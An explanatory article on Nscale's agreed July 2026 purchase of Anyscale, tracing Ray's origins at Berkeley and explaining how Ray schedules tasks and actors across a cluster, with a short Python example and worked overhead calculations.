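# Anyscale and the Ray framework: what Nscale agreed to buy in July 2026

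## The deal and the two companies

Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out computing for AI, has agreed to buy Anyscale, a software company in San Francisco. The two companies announced the deal on 30 July 2026. They did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg put it at about $1.65 billion. The creators of Ray, free software that began at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Anyscale in 2019 to sell a paid service built on Ray. Ray takes one program written in Python, the language most AI developers use, and runs it on many machines at once.

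Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, the company built around Ray, with its staff, its customers and its paid product, the Anyscale Platform. Ray itself is not for sale in the ordinary sense. Anyone may download and use it without paying Anyscale, and since October 2025 it has been hosted by the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

### Why AI work needs many machines

Most of the computing that Nscale rents out comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, but they also suit AI models, because running a model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. That work splits into small calculations, most of which don't have to wait for the others.

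One GPU is often too slow. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model running on one GPU can describe twenty photographs a second. It would need nearly six days to describe ten million, while a hundred GPUs could in principle finish in about 83 minutes. Training, in which a model learns from examples, is harder still because the largest models do not fit into a single GPU's memory, so developers have to split the model as well as the data across several GPUs.

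AI developers therefore work with clusters, which are groups of networked machines that work as one. Each machine is called a node and may hold several GPUs. Software has to divide the job among the nodes by deciding which node handles which photographs. It also has to send the data there, gather the results and detect when a node has stopped responding. Dividing the work unevenly wastes computing time. If one of the hundred GPUs in the example receives twice its share of photographs, it needs 167 minutes, and the other ninety-nine stand idle for half of that time. Breakdowns also become more frequent as the cluster grows. If a node fails once in a thousand days on average, a cluster of a thousand nodes loses about one every day, and a training run that lasts for weeks has to keep going despite all of those losses.

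Ray divides up the work and monitors it. According to SiliconANGLE, Ray can automatically replace a server that fails during training, so developers don't have to write their own recovery code. SiliconANGLE also says Ray reduces network traffic by putting a model and its data on the same machine. A very large dataset will still occupy many machines.

Anyscale's founders argue that the problem has become harder since they started. They cite reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and favouring what scored well. A single reinforcement learning job mixes training with inference (running the model to get its output) and often simulation, and each makes different demands on the hardware. The founders also say that software must now account for how a data centre's machines are arranged and which kinds of chip they contain. Anyscale sells software to address this problem,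 so it has an interest in saying the problem has grown, but its description of the technique is fair.

A developer without a cluster can rent one. The established providers are general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose machines run shop websites and payrolls as well as AI. A neocloud is a newer cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) places Nscale in this group, with CoreWeave and Nebius among its competitors. Reuters' definition goes further than the usual one by saying that a neocloud owns and operates its data centres, GPUs and software. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* describes Nscale more bluntly as an "AI chip rental business".

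Nscale supplies machines and Anyscale supplies software for running workloads on such machines, so the two may have the same customers. Anyscale's software currently runs on the clouds of all the major providers. In *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*, Dina (2026) treats the purchase as a step from renting out raw GPUs towards selling the software that customers run on them.

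### What the companies announced

The two sides signed a definitive agreement, a binding contract under which ownership of the company passes only at closing, once the parties have met the contract's conditions. Nscale (2026) headlined its press release "Nscale Acquires Anyscale", and some news headlines were similar, but in the text Nscale wrote that it had agreed to acquire Anyscale and expected to close in the second half of 2026, subject to closing conditions and regulatory approvals. Nscale did not identify the regulators or list the conditions.

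Anyscale's entire team, about 200 people in the United States, Europe and India, is to join Nscale. The team is a substantial part of what Nscale is buying, because rivals can copy Ray's code for free but would find it harder to match the expertise of the people who know it best. Anyscale is to keep its brand and its existing customers, who can still choose where to run their work. Over time, they will also be able to run Anyscale's software on Nscale's machines. Anyscale told customers this would give them access to more GPUs, and stressed that its platform would still run on all the major clouds after the deal closes.

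Nscale also promised to join the PyTorch Foundation, as a platinum member according to Anyscale. Neither company said how long any of these arrangements would last. The promise that customers "will remain free to choose" matters a good deal to a company that runs Anyscale's software on Amazon's machines today, but the public version sets no penalty for breaking it.

The price is much less well sourced than the other terms. Nscale and Anyscale left the financial terms out of their announcement, and Nscale declined to give them when asked. The figure of about $1.65 billion comes from Bloomberg, which attributed it to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Reuters and Dina repeated the number but credited Bloomberg, so their reports don't independently confirm it. People close to a deal are often right about its price, and Bloomberg's figure is the best estimate available. The form of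 payment is not public either. Nscale might be paying in cash, its own shares or a mix of the two, and a headline price can include sums due only if the business meets later targets.

### Whether the deal has closed

No closing had been announced or reported in the news by 5 December 2026. The clearest descriptions of the deal's status date from the summer. Fenwick, Anyscale's law firm since the company's formation, called the acquisition "pending". Anyscale wrote about its plans "post-closing", and SiliconANGLE reported that Nscale expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year.

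Public sources show that Nscale has agreed to buy Anyscale and is due to take it over at a later date, but they don't report that the purchase has closed. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the deal is still pending, because a private company can complete a purchase without telling the press. Still, Nscale spent the autumn courting investors, who would have welcomed news of a completed acquisition. The delay isn't suspicious, since the period Nscale had set for the closing ran until 31 December.

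### Nscale before and after the agreement

Nscale is younger than Anyscale, the company it wants to buy. Dina (2026), in *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog*, traces Nscale's origin to Arkon Energy, a crypto-mining company in Melbourne. Crypto miners earn digital currency by running large numbers of chips around the clock, so they need cheap electricity and buildings that can keep hot machines cool. AI data centres need both as well, which helps explain the change of business.

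Nscale was spun out of Arkon and has used its present name only since May 2024. Its founder, Josh Payne, is its chief executive. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a reorganisation in May 2026 made a new English company, Nscale Limited, the parent of both the existing Nscale business and Arkon.

Payne distinguishes Nscale from providers that only buy GPUs and rent them out. "We build and own every layer ourselves," he said in the July announcement, listing power, data centres, computing and software. In 2026 this was still partly a plan. In *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, Deutscher (2026) counted five working facilities across Ireland, Norway and Portugal in September. Four were colocation sites, which Nscale shares with other organisations. Another eleven projects were under way. Nscale had put 25,000 GPUs into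 service, compared with the 461,000 it listed as "active and contracted".

By the end of August 2026, Nscale had $103.4 billion in customer commitments, Rijo reports, with up to $88.4 billion of that coming from two companies, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic. The Anthropic agreements, worth up to $44.6 billion, came in August, after the Anyscale announcement. They commit Nscale to supplying computing capacity that draws about 460 megawatts of electricity at a campus in West Virginia. Anyscale would bring customers that want help running their AI work and may need far less hardware than Anthropic does.

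Nscale's valuation has risen quickly. On 9 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion in a Series C round, a later-stage sale of shares to private investors (Martinez-Pogue, 2026, *AI Startup Nscale Hits $14.6B Valuation, Backed By Nvidia*). The backers included Nvidia, which designs the GPUs used in Nscale's data centres, and the computer maker Lenovo. A valuation of this kind applies the price of the newly sold shares to the whole company. It is based on what a few investors were willing to pay in one month, so it is a weak guide to what the whole company would sell for.

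Nscale negotiated for Anyscale while preparing its own initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. It had sent a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, on 17 February. It revised the draft three times before filing publicly on 18 September for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley advised Nscale on the purchase and are among the banks leading the share sale, and the law firm Latham & Watkins acts for Nscale in both.

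The September prospectus left the number of shares and their price blank, so the $35 billion valuation often quoted for Nscale comes from elsewhere. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* attributes it to reports of what the company would seek, which would be 2.4 times the March valuation. Also in September, Nscale closed a further private round of $3.36 billion, led by the investment firm Third Point. It had wanted $3.5 billion, and $1 billion from Nvidia had still to arrive, according to Stanciuc's *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026).

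The listing then slipped. On 10 November The Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were considering a pause until 2027. Reuters repeated the report in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) but could not verify it. Three days later, Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, still described the share sale as upcoming.

Firmer reports followed in early December. A story on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), cites unnamed people familiar with the plans who expected the IPO in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still move in either direction. A second Eastmoney story, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes the delay to investors' wavering confidence in AI infrastructure and to obstacles at Nscale's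 building projects in Britain and Norway.

The two companies have not disclosed the terms that determine whether the postponement matters for Anyscale. If Nscale is paying with cash it already holds, the purchase can close on schedule whatever happens to the New York listing. If Anyscale's owners are to receive Nscale shares, they will have to wait longer to sell them on a public market, and the value of what they agreed to in July will change with investors' opinion of Nscale.

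## From a Berkeley laboratory to a company

Ray began as a tool that Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz, two doctoral students at Berkeley, wrote for their own use. They were studying machine learning, and their experiments needed more than one computer. They kept writing software to spread the work across computers, often for a single project, and then had to start again for the next. Nishihara recalls in a Weights & Biases podcast interview, *Robert Nishihara*, that they expected to finish a general version in about a month.

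They had some reason for confidence, because people around them had recently created Apache Spark, free software for processing large amounts of data on many machines, and had founded a company to sell a paid version.

### Spark and the Berkeley laboratories

Berkeley's computer scientists run a series of laboratories that each last about five years. In Weights & Biases' *Ion Stoica*, the professor Ion Stoica describes specialists in machine learning, databases and computer systems sharing one open room. RADLab came first, followed by AMPLab and RISELab, which a web history titled *UC Berkeley* dates to 2011–2016 and 2017–2021. RISE stands for "real-time intelligent secure execution". According to MITCNC's *Ion Stoica*, Stoica led RISELab, where ten or more professors worked on software for making fast, secure decisions from live data.

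Spark dates from 2009, while RADLab was still running, but it matured in AMPLab. A postdoctoral researcher wanted to enter Netflix's $1 million contest for the best recommendation system, and asked Stoica's group what software could handle the large amount of data involved. The group suggested Hadoop, which divides a job among many machines. But Hadoop read its data from disk and wrote it back on every pass, and most learning algorithms make many passes, so the work was very slow. Matei Zaharia, a student, created Spark, which kept the data in memory between passes.

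As companies began using Spark, they asked who would maintain it after Zaharia graduated. Stoica says the group offered the project to an existing Hadoop company, which turned it down. In 2013 Stoica, Zaharia and several colleagues founded Databricks instead. Spark stayed free, and Databricks sold a hosted version, running Spark for customers on rented cloud machines. The founders believed the company could not succeed if the free software failed, so they put much of their effort into the software. Anyscale later adopted the same plan.

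At a conference in March 2017, Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor who advised both AMPLab and RISELab, gave a lighter account of how Spark led to Ray. According to BigDATAwire's *Meet Ray, the Real-Time Machine-Learning Replacement for Spark* (2017), he said machine learning students had taken their complaints about Hadoop to Zaharia, a systems student, who solved the problem and got the credit. Jordan's students noticed how "important and famous" Zaharia became, and the next group decided to write the system themselves.

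### Why Spark suited reinforcement learning badly

In autumn 2015 Nishihara and Moritz took Stoica's graduate course on computer systems. For their project they trained models on several machines at once. Stoica suggested Spark, and they modified it into a version called SparkNet. They ran into trouble when they turned to reinforcement learning.

A program can learn a board game by playing thousands of simulated games. It chooses each move by running its current model, which is called inference. It then trains the model on the results and uses the improved model to play the next batch of games. Nishihara's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Simulations often run on ordinary processors (CPUs), while training needs GPUs. Developers can divide both the simulations and the training among many machines quite easily, but the two processes must keep exchanging games and updated models.

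Spark splits a dataset into parts, performs the same operation on every part and waits for the last machine to finish before it starts the next stage. Computer scientists call this bulk synchronous processing. It works well for counting words in equal piles of documents, because every machine finishes at about the same time. Simulated games vary far more in length, so even if every machine gets the same number of games, most machines sit idle until the longest game ends.

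A task inside a Spark stage also could not start new tasks or communicate with other tasks in the stage, so a program that found a promising line of play could not immediately send more machines to explore it. Stoica adds that Spark ran on Java technology, which had poor support for GPUs at the time. Spark still did very well at processing data, which is what its designers had built it for.

### The requirements paper of 2017

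In *Real-Time Machine Learning* (2017), Nishihara, Moritz and eight colleagues, including Stoica and Jordan, turned these frustrations into a specification. Their example is a robot that has to reach a goal in an unfamiliar place. Video and laser sensors feed several competing models of its surroundings. A neural network helps choose each action, while a search program simulates millions of action sequences and concentrates on the most promising. All of this has to happen fast enough to steer the robot as it moves.

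The paper lists seven requirements drawn from such cases. For speed, the system must complete small tasks within milliseconds and handle millions of them a second. For flexibility, it must let running tasks create new ones, support tasks that differ widely in length and in the hardware they need, and let any task depend on the results of any others rather than on a whole earlier stage. It must also recover from failures without special code in each application, and help programmers find errors and see where a program spends its time.

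According to the paper, none of these is difficult to achieve alone, but combining them required a new system. Dask, another Python tool, could create tasks as it ran, but its single central scheduler forced a trade-off between quick responses and high volume. Open MPI, which came from scientific computing, was fast enough but left programmers to write much of the recovery code themselves.

To show that one system could meet the whole list, the group built a prototype and used it to train a program to play an Atari video game. Each task took only about 7 milliseconds. Spark took nine times as long as a plain single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time. The prototype was seven times faster than the plain program, and so 63 times faster than Spark.

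The figure of 63 comes from a workload that alternated between simulating the game and computing actions in regular stages, which is the pattern Spark follows anyway. Nishihara and colleagues attributed Spark's poor result to overhead, the fixed time needed to start and track each task, which is large relative to a task that lasts 7 milliseconds. The test therefore supports the demand for speed but is much weaker evidence for the demands about flexibility, which it hardly exercised. Because they could not easily divide the GPU work in Spark, they gave Spark an advantage by counting that work as if it had been divided perfectly with no overhead. For someone deciding whether to use a cluster at all, the sevenfold gain over the plain program is the more useful number.

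Nishihara had allowed a month for the work, but it took several years. In *A brief history of the Ray ecosystem*, Stephanie Wang (2024), a lead author of Ray who also worked at Anyscale, dates the start of development to 2016 and the first numbered release, 0.1, to May 2017. She lists a first version in the programming language Rust, a prototype in C++ and another in C. The team rewrote Ray's core in 2018, began a second rewrite in 2019 and released version 1.0 in 2020.

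### Three founders or four

Accounts differ on who founded Anyscale. The company's launch announcement of December 2019, *Founders of Open Source Project Ray Launch Anyscale with $20.6M in Funding* (Nishihara, 2019), named Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica as Ray's creators and as founders of the company "along with" Jordan. Casado and Horowitz (2019) likewise wrote in *Why We’re Investing in Anyscale* that "the four of them have co-founded Anyscale". Martin Casado and Ben Horowitz are partners at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the first large investment and took a board seat, so they had good reason to know who the founders were. By July 2024, however, Anyscale was crediting a "trio" that did not include Jordan.

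Jordan should count as a co-founder, because both accounts from the time of the founding name him as one. The later version may reflect who stayed active in the business, though Anyscale did not explain the change. Jordan was an adviser on Ray itself. Casado and Horowitz credit Nishihara and Moritz with developing it under the two professors' guidance.

Stoica had founded companies before and was the first chief executive of Databricks. He has said he took that job because none of the founders was sure of staying in it for long. Nishihara and Moritz were committed to Anyscale and did not interview for other jobs. Nishihara became chief executive, and The Org's *Philipp Moritz* lists Moritz as chief technology officer. Stoica became executive chairman and shared some of the chief executive's duties. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Databricks, was backing the same professor and business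 plan a second time.

At its launch, Anyscale named four companies that were using Ray: Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and Ant Financial, the Chinese payments group now called Ant Group. Intel, for instance, applied it to the models behind its chip tests. The 2017 paper lists all four companies among the donors that supported the research. Because they already had ties to the Berkeley group, their use of Ray was little evidence of how many companies without such ties would want it.

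### A market that arrived late

Anyscale first described itself as a "distributed programming platform company". Its product was a hosted version of Ray for developers whose Python programs had outgrown their own computers. Stoica compared it to an "infinite laptop". A developer would write and edit a program locally, and Anyscale would package it, run it in the cloud and add machines as needed. Nishihara said in the podcast that some of Ray's users were not doing machine learning.

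The investors' argument was mostly about AI. Casado and Horowitz wrote that the computing behind the leading AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months. At that rate, the computing used grows about 39-fold in 18 months, and developers could only fill the gap by using more chips at once. The 3.4-month figure described a handful of record-breaking projects, however, and ordinary companies were not attempting work on the scale of AlphaGo.

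The founders Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) have since admitted, in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation*, that when they started Anyscale "the vast majority of companies didn't need to scale compute for AI". People kept asking them whether a single machine wasn't enough. Ant Group was the first large company to rely on Ray in its daily operations, and Uber and Pinterest were among the next. The founders' account does not fit well with the "massive popularity" that the investors had announced in 2019. It is more believable because it gives the founders less to boast about, although it also lets them say they were right before everyone else.

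At the company's 2022 conference, Nishihara was still talking about scaling "machine learning and Python workloads", according to Intel Capital's *Anyscale Unveils Ray 2.0 and Anyscale Innovations at Ray Summit 2022* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and many more companies soon had work that would not fit on one machine. Anyscale turned its business towards training and running these models and preparing data for them. By 2024 it was calling itself "the compute platform for any AI workload".

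Ray's creators had designed it from the start to mix different kinds of work, so it had to change direction less than Anyscale did. Even reinforcement learning has regained importance, and the founders say that they have "come full circle". When Ray was new, researchers used reinforcement learning mainly on games and simulated robots, and few businesses had found a use for it. AI developers now use it to train language models to reason through problems and act as agents.

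### A new chief executive

Anyscale (2024) announced on 31 July that Keerti Melkote would replace Nishihara as chief executive. Melkote had founded Aruba Networks, a maker of networking equipment, in 2001 and took it public in 2007. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a larger computer company, bought Aruba for $3 billion in 2015, and Melkote stayed on to run it until 2021.

Nishihara had suggested the change to the board about six months earlier, so that he could concentrate on the product while someone more experienced raised revenue. Albergotti (2024), in *Anyscale, software provider for OpenAI and other major firms, hires new CEO*, reports that he had little enthusiasm for making sales pitches. Horowitz, whose firm is known for wanting founders to run their own companies, was a bit surprised, and Nishihara had to reassure the board that he was still committed. In his new job he worked with customers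 and had a say in the product and strategy. This account comes largely from Nishihara, in an exclusive interview that Anyscale arranged, so a less friendly version might exist. That he stayed at the company is some evidence for his account.

Anyscale wanted to sell to large businesses, which were beginning to move generative AI from trials into everyday use. Its press release described "a year of 4x revenue growth", while Nishihara wrote in an Anyscale post welcoming Melkote that revenue was on track to quadruple that year. Nishihara's statement is partly a forecast, and neither source gave revenue in dollars, so Anyscale may have been growing quickly from a small base.

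### Where the founders are now

Melkote was still chief executive when Nscale agreed to buy the company in July 2026. Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica signed the October 2025 announcement of Ray's move to the PyTorch Foundation. Jordan is now an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a senior researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, according to the BBVA Foundation.

Stoica has kept a position at Berkeley throughout. In June 2026 the CC Summit, a conference on secure computing, listed him as a Berkeley professor, executive chairman of both Databricks and Anyscale, and director of the Sky Computing Lab, which succeeded RISELab. HumanX's *Ion Stoica* also lists him as chairman of Arena, a company he co-founded that grew out of Chatbot Arena, another Berkeley project that ranks language models by users' votes.

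Before the Sky laboratory opened, Stoica told Weights & Biases that he expected more specialised clouds, especially for machine learning, and wanted to build software that would hide the differences between providers. Nscale is one of these specialised clouds, and it is buying a company whose chairman has spent years trying to make clouds interchangeable. In their July announcements, neither company named a post for him or any other founder after the purchase.

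## How Ray runs one program on many machines

Nishihara and Moritz designed Ray to need only small changes to an ordinary Python program. A developer marks the functions that may run elsewhere, and Ray finds a machine for each call, sends the data there and keeps track of the result. The Berkeley group presented the paper *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in 2018. It reports that seven lines of changes got one reinforcement learning program running on many processors, though making it fast took further changes.

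### Tasks, actors and object references

Developers build Ray programs from three things. A task is a function call that runs on some machine in the cluster and keeps no memory afterwards. An actor is a long-lived worker process that keeps its state between calls. An object reference is a ticket for a result that may not exist yet. This short program uses all three to write a caption for a photograph:

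```python
import ray

@ray.remote
def shrink(path):
    return resize(load_photo(path))

@ray.remote(num_gpus=1)
class Captioner:
    def __init__(self):
        self.model = load_model()

    def caption(self, photo):
        return self.model(photo)

captioner = Captioner.remote()
small = shrink.remote("beach.jpg")
text = captioner.caption.remote(small)
print(ray.get(text))
```

The first line loads the library, and Ray starts automatically at the first remote call. The line `@ray.remote` marks the function below it, `shrink`, as able to run on another machine. The function is ordinary Python that opens a photograph and returns a smaller copy. The names `load_photo`, `resize` and `load_model` stand for functions that the developer writes or takes from another library.

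The second `@ray.remote` marks a class, which bundles data with the functions that use it, and `num_gpus=1` reserves a GPU for it. Python runs `__init__` when the actor starts, so the model loads only once and stays in memory. The `caption` function then applies the model to each photograph that arrives. If captioning were a task, each call would have to load the model again, which could easily take longer than writing the caption.

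In the last four lines, `Captioner.remote()` first starts the actor on a node with a free GPU. `shrink.remote("beach.jpg")` submits a task and returns immediately, so `small` holds an object reference while the shrinking goes on elsewhere. The next line passes that reference to the actor and gets back another reference, `text`. Only `ray.get(text)` makes the program wait until the caption exists, and `print` then displays it.

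`shrink` may run on a machine that doesn't have beach.jpg, so the developer has to put the photograph on storage that every node can read or have Ray send it along. The same applies to Python packages, according to Ray's *Key Concepts*.

A program runs no faster with Ray if it waits for each task to finish before submitting the next. In an example from Ray's *Tips for first-time users*, a program that calls `ray.get` after submitting each of four one-second tasks takes 4.02 seconds, as long as it would without Ray. If it submitted all four before calling `ray.get`, it would need about one second on a machine with four free cores.

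Another function, `ray.wait`, returns as soon as a chosen number of results is ready. Moritz and colleagues added it so a learning program could train on short simulated games while longer ones were still running.

An actor normally handles its calls one at a time, in order, so a developer who wanted to caption photographs on a hundred GPUs would start a hundred captioning actors and divide the photographs among them. Tasks are easier to spread evenly because Ray can send each one to any free node. Actors suit work that keeps using the same model or makes many small changes to the same data.

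### A graph that grows as the program runs

Ray also works out the order of calls from the references passed between them, so the developer doesn't write a schedule. In the program above, `caption` needs the result of `shrink`, so Ray doesn't start `caption` until the small photograph exists. Two calls that share no references can run at the same time.

Computer scientists draw such dependencies as a graph, in which points represent calls and their results, and arrows connect them. Moritz and colleagues use three kinds of arrow. Data arrows link a call to its inputs and outputs, and control arrows link a task to any further tasks it starts. "Stateful" arrows link successive calls to the same actor, because each call may depend on changes made by the one before. Ray can also use this record of what produced each result, called lineage, to recreate lost results.

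One example program learns by simulation. It starts ten simulator actors and repeats a cycle 100 times. In each cycle, every simulator tries out the current policy, the program's rule for choosing actions, and a separate task uses the ten outcomes to improve it. That makes 1,000 simulator calls and 100 updates, but the program calls `ray.get` only once, at the end. It can therefore submit the whole sequence before the first simulation finishes, and each cycle starts when its policy is ready.

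The graph can also change in response to results. A game-playing program might start fifty more tasks to explore a promising move, which Ray could not have planned for in advance. Moritz and colleagues list this as a limitation as well as a strength, because a scheduler without the full graph will sometimes assign a task to a poorly chosen machine.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the program also calls `find_faces.remote(small)`, a second task that looks for faces in the shrunken photograph. In Ray 2.48, according to Ray's *Task Lifecycle*, the driver (the process running the main program) packs the code of `find_faces` into bytes and stores it with the control service on the head node, the machine that coordinates the cluster. The driver does this once per function, no matter how many times the program calls it.

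The driver also writes a short specification of the call, listing the function, the hardware it needs and its arguments. The specification includes small arguments directly. The driver puts large ones in the object store, the shared memory on each node where Ray keeps results, and includes references to them instead. `find_faces.remote(small)` then returns a reference to the call's future result, and the main program continues.

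In the background, Ray waits for the shrunken photograph and then looks for a worker, a process that can run the task. It sends a request to a raylet, the program that manages the workers on one node. The raylet is usually on the driver's own node or the node that holds most of the task's data. It either lends the driver a worker or replies with the address of another node for the driver to try.

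That reply can be wrong, as Lu (2026) explains in *Scaling Ray for AI workloads to 10k node clusters* on Anyscale's blog. Each node keeps its own copy of a list of the cluster's free resources. If node A is full, it uses its copy to pick node B and provisionally subtracts the task's needs from B's free resources. But B may have filled up since the last update, in which case B rejects the request and the search continues. In a small cluster, updates arrive quickly and such mistakes matter little.

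Before the driver gets a worker, Ray copies any missing inputs into the object store on that worker's node. The driver then sends the specification to the worker, which unpacks the function and its arguments and runs it. A result of up to 100 kilobytes goes straight back to the driver, according to Ray's *Anti-pattern* page on returning references from tasks. A larger result stays in the object store on the worker's node until another call needs it. If the driver calls `ray.get`, Ray copies the result to the driver's node.

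Workers on the same node can read the same stored data directly, so eight tasks can use one 10-gigabyte array without each making a copy. Ray never changes a stored object, which makes this sharing safe and keeps copies on different nodes identical. A task that needs a different array must create a new one. Ray moves objects to disk when the store runs short of memory.

### Choosing a node

Ray detects how many CPUs and GPUs each node has, and programmers can specify how many each task or actor needs. A task gets one CPU by default. According to Ray's *Scheduling*, Ray chooses a node by first excluding those that lack the required hardware, so a task that needs a GPU never runs on a node without one. If no node qualifies, the task waits until one that does joins the cluster.

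Ray then scores the remaining nodes by how busy they are. A node with less than half its resources in use scores 0, and a busier node's score is the fraction in use. Ray picks at random from the lowest-scoring fifth of the cluster, which would be ten nodes in a cluster of 50. It chooses at random because many nodes make these decisions at once, and if each picked the emptiest node, they could all send their tasks to the same place.

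For tasks, Ray normally considers the location of large inputs before this ranking. Sending 10 gigabytes over a network that carries 25 gigabits a second takes at least 3.2 seconds, so a two-second task runs faster on the node that already has the data. When Moritz and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks on two nodes, tasks with inputs of 10 to 100 megabytes took 10 to 100 times as long if Ray ignored where the inputs were. Ray doesn't consider data location for actors, or for tasks whose developer has chosen a different placement strategy.

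The CPU and GPU counts are only bookkeeping. Ray's *Accelerator Support* explains that a developer can declare eight GPUs on a machine that has four, and Ray will assign work to all eight. Problems arise when a task tries to use a GPU that doesn't exist. Ray specifies which GPUs each worker should use through a setting that most machine learning software follows. By default, an actor with no declared resource requirements needs one free CPU to start but counts as using none afterwards, so any number of them can run on one node.

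When a cluster contains several GPU models, a job may need a specific model as well as a certain number of GPUs. Since version 2.49, developers have been able to label nodes and request one with a matching label, as Ray's *Use labels to control scheduling* describes. A training job might require the H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, while a lighter job can run on any GPU. Ray automatically labels each GPU node with its chip model, and developers can add other labels, such as a machine's region. The feature is still in beta.

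Some jobs need all of their machines at once. If a training job needs 16 GPUs and gets only ten, those ten sit idle until the rest are available. Two such jobs could block each other indefinitely, each holding GPUs that the other needs. Developers avoid this with a placement group, which reserves all of the requested resources or none. They request CPUs and GPUs in bundles, each small enough to fit on one node.

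Ray reserves a group of resource bundles only if it can supply all of them. Ray's *Placement Groups* gives the example of a node with one CPU and one GPU left. If a program asks for one bundle with a CPU and another with two GPUs, Ray reserves neither, and the CPU stays available to others. Developers can ask Ray to pack the bundles closely together, which makes communication faster, or to spread them over different nodes, so that the failure of one node affects fewer of them.

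Packing work close together matters most on the newest hardware. Lu gives the example of an Nvidia rack with 18 nodes of four GPUs each, 72 in all. A developer can reserve the whole rack as one placement group and start an actor for every GPU.

### A hundred tasks on three machines

Suppose a program has 100 independent tasks that each keep one core busy for two seconds, and it runs on a cluster of three machines with eight cores each. A single core would need 200 seconds. Ray starts 24 tasks at once and another 24 when those finish. After four rounds, 96 tasks are done in eight seconds. The remaining four tasks run in a fifth round, which leaves 20 cores idle. The program finishes in about ten seconds, 20 times faster than on one core.

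Ray also has to do some work for every task, whatever its length. Suppose the driver spends one millisecond on each and deals with them one after another. Sending out all 100 tasks takes a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when the job lasts ten seconds. If each task lasts only one millisecond, the same tenth of a second cancels the whole gain:

| Length of each task | One core without Ray | 24 cores, no overhead | 24 cores, 1 ms of overhead per task |
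|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 200 seconds | 10 seconds | at most 10.1 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 100 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 101 milliseconds |

The driver needs 100 milliseconds to send out the short tasks, and the last one finishes a millisecond later. A single core without Ray would finish sooner. Adding more machines wouldn't help, because nearly all the cores are waiting for the driver.

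Wang puts Ray's overhead at less than one millisecond, and two sets of measurements suggest that it can be much less. Ray's *Anti-pattern* page on over-parallelizing describes a test with 10,000 calls to a function that pauses for ten microseconds and doubles a number. An ordinary Python loop took 0.17 seconds, while the same calls as Ray tasks took 1.6 seconds, or 0.16 milliseconds each. *Add perf metrics for 2.56.0* (khluu, 2026), a set of benchmark results for a Ray release, reports that one program completed about 7,044 tasks a second, or one every 0.14 milliseconds.

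At 0.14 milliseconds per task, the driver would send out the 100 short tasks in 14 milliseconds. The cluster would still be six or seven times as fast as a single core, compared with 20 times for the long tasks. It would be no faster than a single core for tasks that take roughly 0.14 milliseconds each to run.

The usual remedy is to put several small pieces of work into each task. With one millisecond of overhead per task, ten tasks that each handle ten pieces would finish in about 20 milliseconds, because the driver needs ten milliseconds to send them out and the last one runs for ten more. Splitting the same work into 24 tasks, one for each core, would take longer, about 29 milliseconds, because the driver has more tasks to send. In the test with 10,000 calls, batches of 1,000 cut the time to 0.03 seconds, more than five times faster than the ordinary loop.

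Wang says Ray's tasks suit functions that run for about ten milliseconds or more. At 7,044 tasks a second, one driver could keep about 70 cores busy with ten-millisecond tasks, or about 14,000 cores with two-second tasks. A larger cluster needs longer tasks or several processes submitting them. Steps on a GPU can last a few hundred microseconds, which is too short for ordinary Ray tasks. For these, Wang described a faster mode in which the developer fixes the sequence of calls in advance and cannot change it while the program runs. This mode now appears in Ray's documentation as Compiled Graph, which is also in beta.

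Delays in the driver slow real jobs too. Lu describes a job that reorganised a large dataset, in which the driver checked more than a million times whether inputs were ready. Each check took 0.04 milliseconds to run, but only after waiting 5.7 seconds to start. Most of the checks were unnecessary because the inputs already existed, and skipping those made such jobs 9.2% faster.

### The 2018 design and what replaced it

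Ray's creators, Moritz and colleagues, calculated that a cluster of 200 nodes with 32 cores each would run 1.28 million five-millisecond tasks a second. A single central scheduler could not keep up with that rate, so they built a two-level scheduler.

Each node had a local scheduler, which ran new tasks on its own node whenever it could. If the node had too long a queue or lacked the right hardware, the task went to a global scheduler, though most tasks never reached it. For each task that did, the global scheduler added each suitable node's expected queue wait to the time needed to transfer the task's inputs, and chose the node with the lowest total. A database called the global control store kept the records for the whole system, including the location of every object. The team split this store over several machines so it could grow with the cluster.

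Moritz and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's cloud with empty tasks, which did no work and didn't depend on one another. Ray passed a million tasks a second with 60 nodes and 1.8 million with 100, and it finished 100 million tasks in 54 seconds. Throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, although they skipped 70, 80 and 90 nodes because of the cost. Running empty tasks is a reasonable way to measure overhead but a poor way to measure performance on useful work, and they acknowledged that many real programs would scale less well.

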